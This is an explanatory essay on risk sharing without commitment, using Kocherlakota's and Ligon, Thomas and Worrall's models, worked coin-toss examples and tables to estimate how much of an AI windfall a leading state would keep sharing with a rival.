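# Risk-Sharing Without Commitment and How Much of an AI Windfall a Leader Would Keep Sharing

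## Insuring against losing the AI lead when no court can enforce the deal

Risk sharing without commitment is the part of economics that studies mutual insurance among parties whom nobody can force to keep their promises. Two farmers whose crops fail in different years can agree that whoever has a good harvest will feed the other. Since neither can sue, the farmer with grain has only one reason to share it, which is that his own crop may fail next. Economists use the term "limited commitment" for settings like this, where any party may break a promise whenever doing so benefits them.

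States that compete over advanced AI are in a similar position. In September 2026 Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Ten weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. If neither government can be sure of winning, each could hedge by promising the other a share of its gains if it wins, but no court could enforce these promises. Economists already apply this kind of reasoning to AI treaties. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when a voluntary pause in AI development would hold between a leader and a follower six months behind. Sharing a windfall differs from pausing, and an older body of theory fits it better.

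### What two rivals gain by agreeing early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very capable AI, illustrates the gain with a numerical example. In the example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. One of them will achieve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can take nearly everything. The winner will then control 10,000 units and the loser will have 1. Both think they are equally likely to win.

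Each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it ends up with, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. A logarithmic utility function has this property. In base 10, the winner's 10,000 units give a utility of 4 and the loser's single unit gives 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The gamble is therefore worth 100 guaranteed units to each side (its certainty equivalent), while an agreement to split the prize evenly guarantees each side 5,000.

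The deal creates no new resources, but it moves them to the side that gains more utility from them. Giving up 5,000 units lowers the winner's utility from 4 to about 3.7, while receiving them raises the loser's from 0 to about 3.7. Before the race, each side is equally likely to win or lose, so the deal raises each side's expected utility from 2 to about 3.7.

Since each side needs only a little more than 100 units to prefer a deal, 9,800 units remain to bargain over, and both sides prefer any split between 1% and 99% to racing. Lopsided odds narrow the range. If the United States has probability *p* of winning, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) units and China's is 10^(4(1−*p*)). At a 90% chance, the United States would need about 3,981 units and China fewer than 3, leaving a surplus of about 60% of the prize. An even split stays acceptable to both until one side's chance of winning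 passes roughly 92%. At 99%, the favorite needs 91% of the prize, and the surplus is 8.8%.

Forethought also argues that waiting to sign a deal shrinks the expected gains from it. Two parties who share the same information and use it well cannot expect the odds to drift in a known direction, because they would already have adjusted for the drift. The odds will still move, and because the surplus is concave in the odds, a move away from even odds destroys more of it than an equally likely move toward even odds creates. The favorite may still prefer to hold out, but the trailing side can offer it a larger cut for signing now. After the race, the winner has no reason to sign a contract under which it can only pay. Such a deal is therefore most attractive long before anyone has to perform it.

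### How much depends on risk aversion

A party is risk-averse if it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average or, equivalently, if it values each extra unit less than the one before. Forethought gives a milder example, this time with utility equal to the square root of a party's units. Two outcomes are equally likely. In one, the first party has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other, the amounts are swapped. Alone, each party has an expected utility of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. If they pool their units and split them evenly, each has 62.5 for certain and a utility of about 7.91. A deal that benefits both exists whenever the parties are risk-averse and their fortunes don't rise and fall exactly together.

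The logarithm and the square root belong to one family, known as constant relative risk aversion:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq 1),\qquad u(c)=\ln c\quad(\gamma=1).$$

Here *c* is consumption, meaning the resources a party gets to use in a given period. Relative risk aversion, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. At γ = 0 a party does not mind risk. The square root is the case γ = ½ and the logarithm, in any base, is γ = 1, apart from rescalings that affect no choice. "Constant" means that a party's taste for proportional gambles does not change with its wealth. A party that would refuse an even chance of doubling or halving its resources would also refuse it if it were ten times richer.

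Running Forethought's gamble through other members of the family shows how much work the logarithm does.

| Utility function | γ | Certain units worth as much as an even gamble between 10,000 and 1 | Smallest acceptable share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | about 5,000 | about 50% |
| Square root | ½ | about 2,550 | 25.5% |
| Logarithm | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| −1/*c* | 2 | about 2 | 0.02% |

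With square-root utility, a deal still makes sense at even odds, but the favorite would reject an even split once its odds passed about 70%, rather than 92% as under logarithmic utility. With linear utility, a deal offers no gain. A household's γ is a poor guide to a great power's. A leadership that only wants to stay safe and rich at home probably has a high γ, since the first thousand units would give it most of what it wants. One that hopes to spread its values as far as resources allow could have close to linear utility, and Forethought acknowledges that some people's moral aims scale this way. The gamble's value also depends on how the loser fares. If the defeated power kept its present 10 units instead of falling to 1, the gamble would be worth about 316 units under logarithmic utility, three times as much as before.

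### When the insurer is the rival

The benchmark in this literature is full insurance, in which no party's share of total consumption depends on who turned out lucky. An even split of the AI windfall, whatever happens, would be one example, and a fixed 70–30 split would be another. Under the mutuality principle, an old result from the actuary and economist Karl Borch, full insurance is the best a risk-averse group can do. Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, points out that Borch assumed everyone would honor the agreed division, even people free to walk away.

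It is reasonable to assume that a fire insurer will pay valid claims. The company collects its premiums first, its thousands of customers do not all have fires on the same night, and a court can make it pay if it refuses. Two rivals insuring each other against losing the AI lead have none of these safeguards. Neither pays a premium in advance, since each buys its cover with a promise to pay if it wins. Each insures only one policyholder, its competitor. The most serious problem is that payment falls due when the winner has become far stronger than the loser. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident of taking most resources for itself would have a strong selfish reason to default, and that neither a damaged reputation nor sanctions would have much effect on a power beyond anyone's reach. Its suggested remedies range from keeping the two sides' growth in balance to building AI systems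 that bind their own makers to the deal.

Without such devices, the winner will keep sharing only if doing so is in its own interest. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party, at every point, does at least as well by complying as by leaving. A party that leaves gets its fallback, which economists also call autarky, and lives on its own resources from then on, with no help in bad times and no payments to make in good ones. Complying can mean giving something up today for benefits later, so the choice depends on patience. The discount factor, β, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next period's utility relative to this period's. One unit of utility in every period forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − β) in total, which is 10 when β is 0.9 and 2 when β is 0.5. A low β can reflect impatience, but Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) note in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with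 Limited Commitment* that it can also reflect the chance that the relationship ends.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) gives the standard explanation for why a lucky party who cares nothing for the other would still pay. In the model, anyone who is rich today is sure to be poor again later, and pays now in order to receive help then. The models can also include other penalties for breaking the agreement, such as the disgrace or public reprimand a defaulter in a village might face. Ligon and colleagues call these direct penalties and point out that large enough ones would produce full insurance. The interesting cases are those where the penalties are too weak for that, so the agreement depends mainly on the threat of losing future help.

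### From medieval fields to a general theory

The question first got a formal answer in a debate about medieval farming. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had argued that English peasants scattered their land in small strips across the village, even though this reduced the harvest by about a tenth, because they had no other protection against a local crop failure. Miles Kimball doubted that they had no other protection. As Richardson (2005) recounts in *The Prudent Village*, Kimball used repeated games to model "farmers' cooperatives", meaning any circle of kin or friends who lend one another food. Using McCloskey's crop yields to set the numbers, he showed in 1988 that self-interested villagers should have been able to sustain such a circle. Richardson then looked for these cooperatives and found two kinds, religious fraternities and customary poor laws. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*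 (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm that does not mind risk and a worker who does, when either can freely leave the contract for the open labor market. It finds that under the best contract neither would ever want to break, wages vary less than market wages, so the worker is partly but not fully insured.

Kimball had asked only whether insurance of this kind could exist. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, asked how good it could get for two households in like circumstances, and where it would fall furthest short of full insurance. They limited themselves to stationary contracts, in which transfers depend only on who is currently ahead. But Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, observe that when full insurance is out of reach, the best arrangement is history-dependent, so that what a party owes also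 depends on who helped whom before. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, dropped the restriction to stationary contracts and found that the parties eventually become fully insured if, and only if, they are patient enough.

Ligon and colleagues' 2002 article combined these strands in a model of two households that can differ in income and in attitude to risk. Luck can persist from one year to the next, and breaking the agreement can carry a direct penalty. They then applied the model to consumption records from three villages in southern India. Persistent luck is the feature that matters most for AI, since a technological lead carries over from one year to the next. Ligon and colleagues list models of government debt and of business cycles in two countries among those that build on this approach. In these models, the parties are states and no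 international court can enforce their agreements.

### What share would the winner go on honoring?

These models allow a range of partial deals between full insurance and no insurance, and a party that would walk away from a generous deal may stick to a smaller one. A simple example uses numbers from a footnote in Kocherlakota's 1993 paper. Each period, a coin toss gives one of two parties a whole pie of size 1 and the other nothing. Utility is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor β is 0.5. An even split forever is worth about 1.41 to the party that has just won the toss. If that party instead keeps the whole pie and goes without insurance afterward, it gets 1 now and an average of 0.5 units of utility in every later period, for a discounted total of 1.5. Because this is more than 1.41, the winner leaves and full insurance fails.

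If the winner of each toss has to give up only 36% of the pie instead of half, however, it does no worse by staying in the deal. It keeps 64%, which gives it a utility of 0.8 now. From then on it can expect 0.7 per period, the average of 0.8 when it wins and 0.6 when it loses, and at this β that future is worth 0.7 today. The total is 1.5, exactly what it would get by leaving. Under a stationary contract, 36% is therefore the most the winner will give up on each toss without enforcement.

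That figure is the honored share, *s*, the largest fraction of joint output that the leader will keep letting the laggard consume. In the coin-toss world, *s* is fairly large because today's winner has an even chance of losing tomorrow. A country that has won a race to advanced AI may be much less likely to ever need its rival's help, and the early-deal argument leaves open how large *s* could be in that case.

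## The condition under which a lucky party keeps paying

The 36% in the coin-toss example comes from a single inequality, the participation constraint. A party that owes a payment compares two totals. If it stays, it gets the utility of what it consumes after paying, plus the discounted value of remaining in the agreement. If it leaves, it gets the utility of its whole income today, plus the discounted value of its fallback. It pays as long as the first total is at least as large as the second:

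$$u(c_t)+\beta V_{\text{stay}}\;\ge\;u(y_t)+\beta V_{\text{aut}}.$$

Here *y*ₜ is the party's own income this period and *c*ₜ is what it consumes after paying or receiving its transfer. *V*_stay is the total utility it expects from next period onward if the agreement continues, and *V*_aut is what it expects if it lives alone. The inequality must hold for both parties in every period, whatever incomes they have had. If everyone can foresee that one party will eventually leave, its promise of later help has no value to its partner now.

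Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, write the same condition as a cost set against a gain. Paying lowers utility today by Δ*u*, and staying insured raises expected utility by Δ*U* in each later period. When both amounts are constant, a party pays if

$$\Delta u\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\Delta U.$$

The multiplier on the right is 1 when β is 0.5 and 9 when β is 0.9. A fairly patient party will therefore accept a large loss today for a modest gain in every later period.

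### Why the threat is permanent exclusion

The right-hand side of the constraint assumes that a party that refuses to pay once will never receive help again. Without direct penalties, this is the worst threat either side can credibly make.

A party that defaults can always live on its own income, so the other party can't make it worse off than that by withholding payments. Permanent autarky, in which both parties live on their own incomes forever, is also a credible threat. If each side expects the other never to pay again, neither gains anything by paying, so the punisher has no reason to relent. Game theorists call such a plan subgame perfect, meaning that no player would want to depart from it at any point, even after someone has cheated. Kocherlakota proves that no subgame-perfect plan leaves either party worse off than permanent autarky, so if any credible threat can hold a deal together,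 this one can. To find the largest share a winner would honor, it is therefore enough to check whether the winner would do at least as well under the deal as under permanent autarky.

### Can an even split last?

In Kocherlakota's model, two parties divide a pie of size 1 in every period. Their incomes are random, each period's draw is independent of the last, and both have the same chances. Some form of full insurance is self-enforcing if and only if

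$$\frac{u(1/2)}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;u(y_{\max})+\beta V_{\text{aut}}.$$

The left side is the value of consuming half the pie forever, starting now. On the right, *y*_max is the largest income a party can draw. The test uses this income because a party is most tempted to leave when it has the most to keep. Only an even split needs testing. Under a 60–40 split, the party with 40% gains less from staying but is just as tempted to leave when it draws *y*_max, so if it would stay for 40%, it would also stay for half.

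With square-root utility and β at 0.5, the coin toss fails this test because the left side is 1.414 and the right side is 1.5. The fallback adds 0.5 to the right side, since *V*_aut is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 and discounting it by one period halves it.

More patient parties would pass. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, derives a formula for the lowest discount factor at which full insurance enforces itself. For the coin toss it reduces to

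$$\beta^*=\frac{u(1)-u(1/2)}{u(1)-\tfrac12\left[u(1)+u(0)\right]}=\frac{1-0.707}{1-0.5}\approx 0.586.$$

### The best partial deal

When β is only 0.5, the parties can still look for a smaller payment that the winner would make. Let the winner of each toss hand over a share *s* of the pie. At this β, all future periods together carry a weight of β/(1 − β) = 1, so the winner stays if

$$\sqrt{1-s}+\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1-s}+\sqrt{s}\right)\;\ge\;1+\tfrac12.$$

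The two sides are equal at the point of indifference. Doubling both and rearranging gives 3√(1 − *s*) = 3 − √*s*. Squaring gives 9 − 9*s* = 9 − 6√*s* + *s*, so 10*s* = 6√*s*. The solutions are *s* = 0, which means no deal, and √*s* = 0.6, or *s* = 0.36.

Every share between these two solutions is self-enforcing, and no larger share is. Up to an even split, a larger share gives better insurance, so 36% is the best the parties can do. Adjusting payments based on past help would not improve on it. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, show that in a gamble of this kind the best contract becomes stationary once each party has won at least once.

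Comparing the winner's costs and gains at different shares shows why the answer lies between nothing and a half.

| Share the winner pays | Utility it loses today | Discounted utility it gains later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.132 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.183 |
| 36% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.293 | 0.207 |

Giving up the first 1% hurts a winner who has everything very little and greatly helps a loser who has nothing. Each further 1% hurts the winner more and helps the loser less. Raising the loser's share from 36% to 50% would lower the winner's utility today by another 0.093 and add only 0.007 to the value of its future insurance. A winner who would reject an even split is therefore rejecting only the last and least valuable part of the insurance.

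Only the winner's participation constraint limits the deal. Under the 36% deal, a party that has just lost gets 0.6 now and expects 0.7 in discounted future utility, for a total of 1.3. If it left, it would get nothing now and 0.5 later, so it prefers to stay. The winner is indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists say that a constraint that limits the deal in this way "binds". Kocherlakota shows that, in general, the two parties' constraints never bind at the same time, and if a party's constraint binds at one income, it also binds at every higher income. So in the best deal that falls short of full insurance, a party's consumption still rises with its luck, because its partner must let it keep more to stop it from leaving.

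### Patience and risk aversion

With square-root utility, the share that the winner of the coin toss will pay rises quickly with patience, β. It is about 1% when β is 0.1, 12% when β is 0.3 and 36% when β is 0.5, and it reaches 50% when β is 0.586.

Some sharing survives here even when the parties are very impatient, but only because the loser starts with nothing, so the first small transfer has unlimited marginal value. Ligon and colleagues assume instead that everyone has some income in every period. They prove that in this case, without direct penalties, no transfer can last if the discount factor is below a critical value. For example, if β is 0.5 and utility is the square root of income, the winner of the toss must have more than nine times the loser's income before it will pay anything.

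Risk aversion also makes sharing easier to sustain. A party that does not mind risk gains nothing from smoother consumption, so Δ*U* is zero and, as Bell and colleagues point out, that party will never give up anything today. As γ rises, the prospect of losing without help weighs more heavily. The table gives the lowest β at which an even split is self-enforcing, both when the loser of the toss gets nothing and when it gets 10% of the pie.

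| γ | Loser's own income is 0 | Loser's own income is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| ½ | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 1 | any β above 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | any β above 0 | 0.20 |

The entries of "any β above 0" are an artifact of allowing zero consumption. When γ is 1 or more, consuming nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so any risk of it outweighs any gain. The second column is a better guide, and even there, raising γ from ½ to 2 turns a demanding patience requirement into an easy one. Laczó proves that when total income is fixed, greater risk aversion always lowers the patience that full insurance requires.

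### Why a worse life outside makes a better deal inside

In every row where full insurance is possible, the parties need more patience when the loser has some income of its own. That income also affects the size of the payment. An example is the earlier coin toss, with β at 0.5 and square-root utility, except that the loser is now guaranteed a small income out of the same total.

| Loser's own income | What the loser consumes under the best deal | Each party's expected utility per period |
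|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 5% | about 16% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 10% (no transfer) | 0.63 |

A guarantee of 5% cuts the loser's consumption by more than half, and a guarantee of 10% ends the deal. Before each toss, both parties would be better off with no guarantee than with either of these. A guarantee would have to exceed 36% to leave them better off than having none.

The guaranteed income has this seemingly paradoxical effect because it helps only a party that defaults. Under the original deal nobody ever consumed less than 36%, so a floor of 5% adds nothing for a party that keeps its word. But a party that walks away now gets 5% instead of nothing every time it loses. The guarantee therefore raises *V*_aut and makes exclusion less of a threat.

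Laczó cites other economists who have found similar effects. Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull show that insuring people against risks that affect everyone at once can reduce welfare when they share their individual risks informally. Dirk Krueger and Fabrizio Perri argue that wider income inequality can increase insurance so much that inequality in consumption barely rises, or even falls.

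Laczó proves that riskier incomes make full insurance easier to sustain when the total is fixed, under some restrictions on how the risk increases, but she finds counterexamples when the total can vary. In one, each party independently earns either 1.5 or 0.55. Widening the gap to 1.7 and 0.25, without changing the average, raises the lowest β that sustains full insurance from about 0.32 to 0.35. It also reduces what the two parties have to share when only one is lucky, and her example uses a utility function that bends sharply near that level. The counterexamples matter for an AI windfall because nobody knows its size in advance.

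With three parties, two can leave together and go on insuring each other. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) allows for this kind of departure. One example gradually widens the gap between good and bad incomes for three people while holding the average fixed. At first only the full group of three can sustain a deal, and then pairs can as well. With a still wider gap, a pair does so well on its own that the group of three falls apart, though it becomes stable again when the gap grows further. Two AI powers could likewise desert a third, and greater risk would not necessarily hold all three together.

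### When both sides expect a refusal

The 36% deal is only one possible outcome. If each party expects the other to pay nothing, both pay nothing. Bell and colleagues note that this is always an equilibrium, however patient or frightened the parties are. Payments below 36% are also equilibria. Models of self-enforcing insurance still focus on the best deals, and Kocherlakota says he does not try to explain how anyone would reach them.

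The usual reply is that the models are meant to find how much insurance is possible without enforcement. On this reading, the honored share is a maximum, and mutual refusal does not contradict it. Rivals who can talk before the race also have good reason to aim for that maximum, since both expect to gain. Talking does not bind them, but it can settle what each expects of the other, which may be enough to reach the maximum in a game with several equilibria.

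This supports the ceiling well, but it is weaker support for a forecast that parties will reach it. At 36% the winner is exactly indifferent between paying and keeping everything, so the slightest doubt about its rival would lead it to keep everything. Suppose the winner thinks its rival will either keep the deal or never pay at all, and that it will find out which the first time the winner loses. It would have to be about 78% sure that the rival will keep the deal to pay 25% of the pie, and about 46% sure to pay 10%. Two governments that distrust each other may therefore have to settle for sharing far less than the ceiling.

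The reply also creates a problem. If two parties can negotiate the best deal at the start, they should be able to do so again after a default. Permanent exclusion hurts the victim as well as the defaulter, so both would gain by forgiving the default and sharing again. A winner who expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. Kocherlakota therefore expected that allowing for such renegotiation would leave fewer deals sustainable.

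Ligon and colleagues answer that the victim can demand to continue the relationship on the terms that are worst for the defaulter, instead of ending it. Those terms are the best the victim can get, so it will refuse to renegotiate. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, use the same idea to explain lending to states that no court can compel to repay. In their model, a state that misses a payment receives nothing until it has paid enough to give the lender the gains from the relationship, and then normal dealings resume. They show that this deters default as effectively as permanent exclusion would.

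This punishment also works in the coin-toss example. Suppose one party wins and keeps the whole pie. Its rival then gives it nothing until the defaulter next wins and hands over the agreed 36%, at which point the old deal resumes. From the next toss onward, the defaulter's expected total is exactly 1, the same as in permanent autarky. Each time it loses, it gets nothing, as it would alone, and when it wins, handing over the 36% and refusing again are both worth 1.5. The rival keeps everything it wins in the meantime. Its prospects are worth about 1.53, against 1.4 under the ordinary deal, so it has no reason to forgive early.

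## Contracts that remember past payments

In the coin toss, one party always has everything and the other nothing, so they never have a period of similar incomes in which to return a favor. Most relationships do have such periods, since two farmers usually both bring in a decent harvest and two AI powers may spend years roughly level. A party that expects repayment in those periods will give more when its partner is in trouble. Ligon and colleagues worked out the best self-enforcing contract for this more general case. Its payments depend on what happened in the past, but the parties need to remember only one number.

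### One number and a range for each situation

The number is the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities. For households A and B, it is the value B would put on one more unit of consumption, divided by the value A would put on it:

$$\lambda=\frac{u'(c_B)}{u'(c_A)}.$$

Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/*c*, so λ equals A's consumption divided by B's. λ is 1 when the split is even and 2 when A consumes twice as much as B. A higher λ always means a larger share for A. Because the two households divide a known total in each period, λ also determines how much one must pay the other.

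With full insurance, λ never changes. Without enforcement, a constant λ may be out of reach, because one household would leave when its luck was good. Ligon and colleagues prove that each state of the world, meaning each combination of the two incomes, has its own interval of ratios. At the lower end, A gets exactly as much from staying as from leaving, counting both today's consumption and its prospects. At the upper end, the same is true of B. When state *s* occurs, the households update the ratio as follows:

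$$\lambda_t=\begin{cases}\underline{\lambda}_s & \text{if }\lambda_{t-1}<\underline{\lambda}_s\\ \lambda_{t-1} & \text{if }\underline{\lambda}_s\le\lambda_{t-1}\le\overline{\lambda}_s\\ \overline{\lambda}_s & \text{if }\lambda_{t-1}>\overline{\lambda}_s.\end{cases}$$

The parties keep last period's ratio, λ, if it lies in today's interval and otherwise move it to the nearest endpoint. Every change in λ reduces insurance, so they change it only when someone would otherwise leave, and only by enough to prevent that. They bargain over the first ratio, and the rule determines every later one.

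Each endpoint marks the best mix of consumption now and promises for later, not the harshest terms a household would tolerate. A might accept a ratio below the lower endpoint today if B promised it enough extra later, but that would make A's consumption less even without helping anyone.

### Part gift, part loan

Ligon and colleagues illustrate the rule with two households, A and B, that have logarithmic utility and face no direct penalties. If each normally earns 100 and independently has a 10% chance per period of losing half of it, there is a 9% chance that only A loses, a 9% chance that only B loses, and an 82% chance that their incomes are equal because neither or, rarely, both have lost. Solving the model at β = 0.92 gives these intervals, written as A's share of total consumption.

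| Incomes of A and B | A's share of total consumption |
|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 55.3% to 66.7% |
| Equal | 48.7% to 51.3% |
| 50 and 100 | 33.3% to 44.7% |

None of the intervals overlap, so no fixed division can last. Here is how an even split would change under one possible run of luck.

| Period | Incomes of A and B | A's share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 50 | 55.3% | A pays 17.1 |
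| 2 | 100 and 100 | 51.3% | B pays 2.6 |
| 3 | 50 and 50 | 51.3% | B pays 1.3 |
| 4 | 50 and 100 | 44.7% | B pays 17.1 |
| 5 | 100 and 100 | 48.7% | A pays 2.6 |

Full insurance would have required A to pay 25 in the first period. A instead pays 17.1 and then collects a small installment whenever incomes are equal. The installments stop when only one household has a loss, by which time they total about 12 on average. Of the 17.1, A has in effect lent about 12 and given away the other 5.

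Arrangements like this are called "quasi-credit". Ligon and colleagues describe them as loans with no written records or collateral, and with an understanding that the lender may delay or forgive repayment in hard times. In the 1997 version of their paper, they cite Christopher Udry's study of loans in northern Nigeria, where only 3% had collateral. Borrowers who then did well repaid on average 20.4% more than they had borrowed, and those who did badly repaid 0.6% less. Lenders who did badly themselves got back 11.8% more than they had lent, while those who did well got back 5% less.

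Repayment can even require the poorer household to pay the richer one. Suppose incomes can be high, middling or low, and household A helps household B when A's income is high and B's is low. If A's income then falls to middling while B's stays low, B has to pay A at some discount factors, because what B owes from the earlier period exceeds the help it would otherwise get.

### Why a binding constraint erases the past

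In period 4 of the example, A loses half its income after three periods as the creditor. It receives 17.1, the same amount B received in period 1, before either had helped the other. If B had suffered the loss again, it would have received another 17.1, and its old debt would not have added to what it owed afterward.

The reason is the participation constraint. When a household is about to leave, its partner has to offer it exactly what leaving is worth, which depends on the household's income today and its fallback, not on past promises. Kocherlakota shows that the efficient split of that amount between consumption now and promises for later doesn't depend on past promises either. Earlier favors help determine whether the constraint binds, but once it does, they have no further effect. Ábrahám and Laczó (2017), in *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, call this the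 "amnesia" property, and they use "persistence" for the tendency of consumption to stay the same when incomes change only a little.

Forgetting a debt lets the households insure each other better, even though it looks unfair to the creditor. Ligon and colleagues compare the best contract with an ordinary loan that the borrower must repay in the next period whatever happens. If a household that still owes for the last loan is called on to lend, it has to repay and lend at once, which makes leaving more tempting. In their example, an ordinary loan therefore does no better than a stationary contract. Forgiving the debt whenever the borrower has to lend in turn avoids this problem and keeps the benefit of expected repayment, so both sides can lend more.

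Forgiveness works only if households can see each other's losses. Otherwise, Ligon and colleagues note, every household would claim a loss in every period, both to collect help and to cancel its debts. AI rivals would have the same problem if either could hide how far ahead it was.

### How much patience the example requires

Memory makes no difference at high discount factors. Under an even split, the household with 100 consumes 75 when its partner has lost half, so its utility falls by ln(100/75), or about 0.288. In each later period, it has a 9% chance of receiving help worth ln(75/50), or 0.405, and a 9% chance of paying again, so its expected gain is about 0.0106 per period. These future gains outweigh the initial loss if β/(1 − β) is at least 27.1, which means β must be at least about 0.965. Above this threshold, the parties reach full insurance in the long run.

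Below it, a stationary contract deteriorates fast. The first small unit is the most valuable one to transfer, so if the lucky household won't pay even that, it won't pay anything. Measure utility so that one unit is worth 1 to a household with an income of 100. Under logarithmic utility, it is worth 2 to a household with 50. The payer loses 1 today. In each later period, it has a 9% chance of gaining 2 and a 9% chance of losing 1, for a net expected gain of 0.09. It pays only if

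$$1\le\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\times 0.09,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta\ge\frac{1}{1.09}\approx 0.917.$$

A contract with memory can survive at lower discount factors, because the payer also expects installments when incomes are equal. Call the installment *r*. The debtor will pay it only if staying eligible for help is worth at least that much, which gives

$$r=\frac{2\times 0.09\,\beta}{1-0.09\,\beta}.$$

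The creditor's own eligibility for help is also worth *r*. Each further period of equal incomes brings it another installment and renews that eligibility, for a total of 2*r*. It therefore hands over the first unit if

$$r+2r\,\frac{0.82\,\beta}{1-0.82\,\beta}\ge 1.$$

This holds when β is at least about 0.867. Ligon and colleagues give a slightly lower threshold for any insurance to be sustainable, 0.855, although the equations that give 0.867 also reproduce their other thresholds. With either figure, the range of discount factors that allow partial insurance is roughly twice as wide when contracts depend on past payments as when they don't.

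Their remaining threshold, 0.935, lies inside this range. When β is between 0.935 and 0.965, the intervals for the two unequal states each overlap the one for equal incomes but not each other. The division then changes only when one household suffers a loss alone and the other household was the last to do so. At β = 0.95, A consumes 51% of the total after B alone suffers a loss, until A alone suffers one and its share drops to 49%. Below 0.935, the division also changes when incomes become equal again, as it did in period 2 of the example.

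The next table shows how much of the gain from full insurance each type of contract delivers, as Ligon and colleagues calculated it.

| β | Stationary contract | Loan with forgiveness | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.93 | 43% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 9% | 65% | 89% |
| 0.91 | 0% | 47% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 25% | 66% |
| 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

At β = 0.92, the lucky household pays 1 under the stationary contract and 17 under the best one. An estimate based only on stationary contracts can therefore badly understate how much sharing rivals could sustain. The size of the error depends on how often the rivals are level, since remembering past payments adds nothing in the coin-toss example but a great deal in this one.

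Small direct penalties for default also help most near the point where insurance would otherwise collapse. Ligon and colleagues add a penalty worth 5% of the gain from full insurance. At some discount factors, this raises the value of the best contract by as much as 30% of that gain.

### Where the shares settle

Kocherlakota found that the long-run outcome of contracts like these depends on whether any fully insured division is self-enforcing. If one is, every efficient contract eventually reaches full insurance, however unequal the first deal was.

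In the coin toss with square-root utility, for example, when β is 0.7, a party that has just won will accept any permanent share of at least (1 − β/2)², or about 42%. Every fixed split between 42–58 and 58–42 is therefore self-enforcing, and parties who start with one of these keep it. If one party bargained badly and starts with 30%, it consumes 30% until the first time it wins. It would then gain by leaving, so its partner has to raise the party's share to 42%, after which neither share changes again.

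If no fixed split is self-enforcing, each party's consumption never stops moving within fixed bounds. It rises when that party's luck gives it a reason to leave and falls when its partner's luck does the same. The initial bargain stops mattering in the long run, because every efficient contract leads to the same pattern of highs and lows. Imperfect risk sharing is then "always optimal", as Kocherlakota wrote in the published article, and some link between luck and consumption is permanent. This result, like the one about full insurance, relies on every state being able to recur.

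Kocherlakota shows that when only one party is free to leave, some fully insured division can always be sustained, because the other party has to accept whatever terms it gets. In the coin toss at β = 0.5, no fixed split holds between two free parties, but a free party facing a bound one would stay for a constant 56%. The bound party then consumes a steady 44%, for a utility of about 0.66 per period, compared with an average of 0.70 under the 36% deal between two free parties. The bound party is better insured but worse off, because it can no longer win better terms by threatening to leave.

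### What a leader keeps after its lead has peaked

The political model in Dixit, Grossman and Gul's *A Theory of Political Compromise* is closer to an AI race than village farming is. Two parties share a fixed pie in every period, and the one in power has full authority to divide it. The balance of power shifts at random, making each party stronger or weaker. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power. Ligon and colleagues point out that this result follows from their updating rule.

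The same thing would happen with two AI powers. Suppose they together produce one unit of output per period, and the leader could take 90% of it on its own with a large lead or 70% with a small one. In each period, the two powers are equally likely to be ahead, and a large lead is as likely as a small one. With logarithmic utility and β = 0.5, full insurance is impossible, and the updating rule gives the following shares.

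| What the leader could take alone | What it keeps if it has just overtaken its rival | What it keeps if it has held a 90% lead since overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 67% |
| 70% | 54% | 67% |

A leader that pulls ahead to 70% lets the laggard consume 46%. If its lead then widens to 90%, its participation constraint binds again, and the laggard has to let it keep 67%. When the lead shrinks back to 70%, the leader still keeps 67%, because that share lies in the interval for a 70% lead and the rule leaves it unchanged until the laggard overtakes. A brief spurt by the leader can therefore reduce the laggard's consumption by 13% of output per period long after the spurt ends.

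The laggard's past transfers do not increase what it receives later. Suppose it once held a 90% lead for ten periods in a row and handed over 23% of output in each, raising its rival's consumption from 10% to 33%. If the rival then takes a 90% lead, the laggard consumes 33%, exactly what it would have consumed if it had never had to share. Its transfers kept the agreement alive, but they don't entitle it to a larger share once the rival is ahead and could walk away. A government that shares generously while it is ahead should therefore not expect to receive more later out of gratitude.

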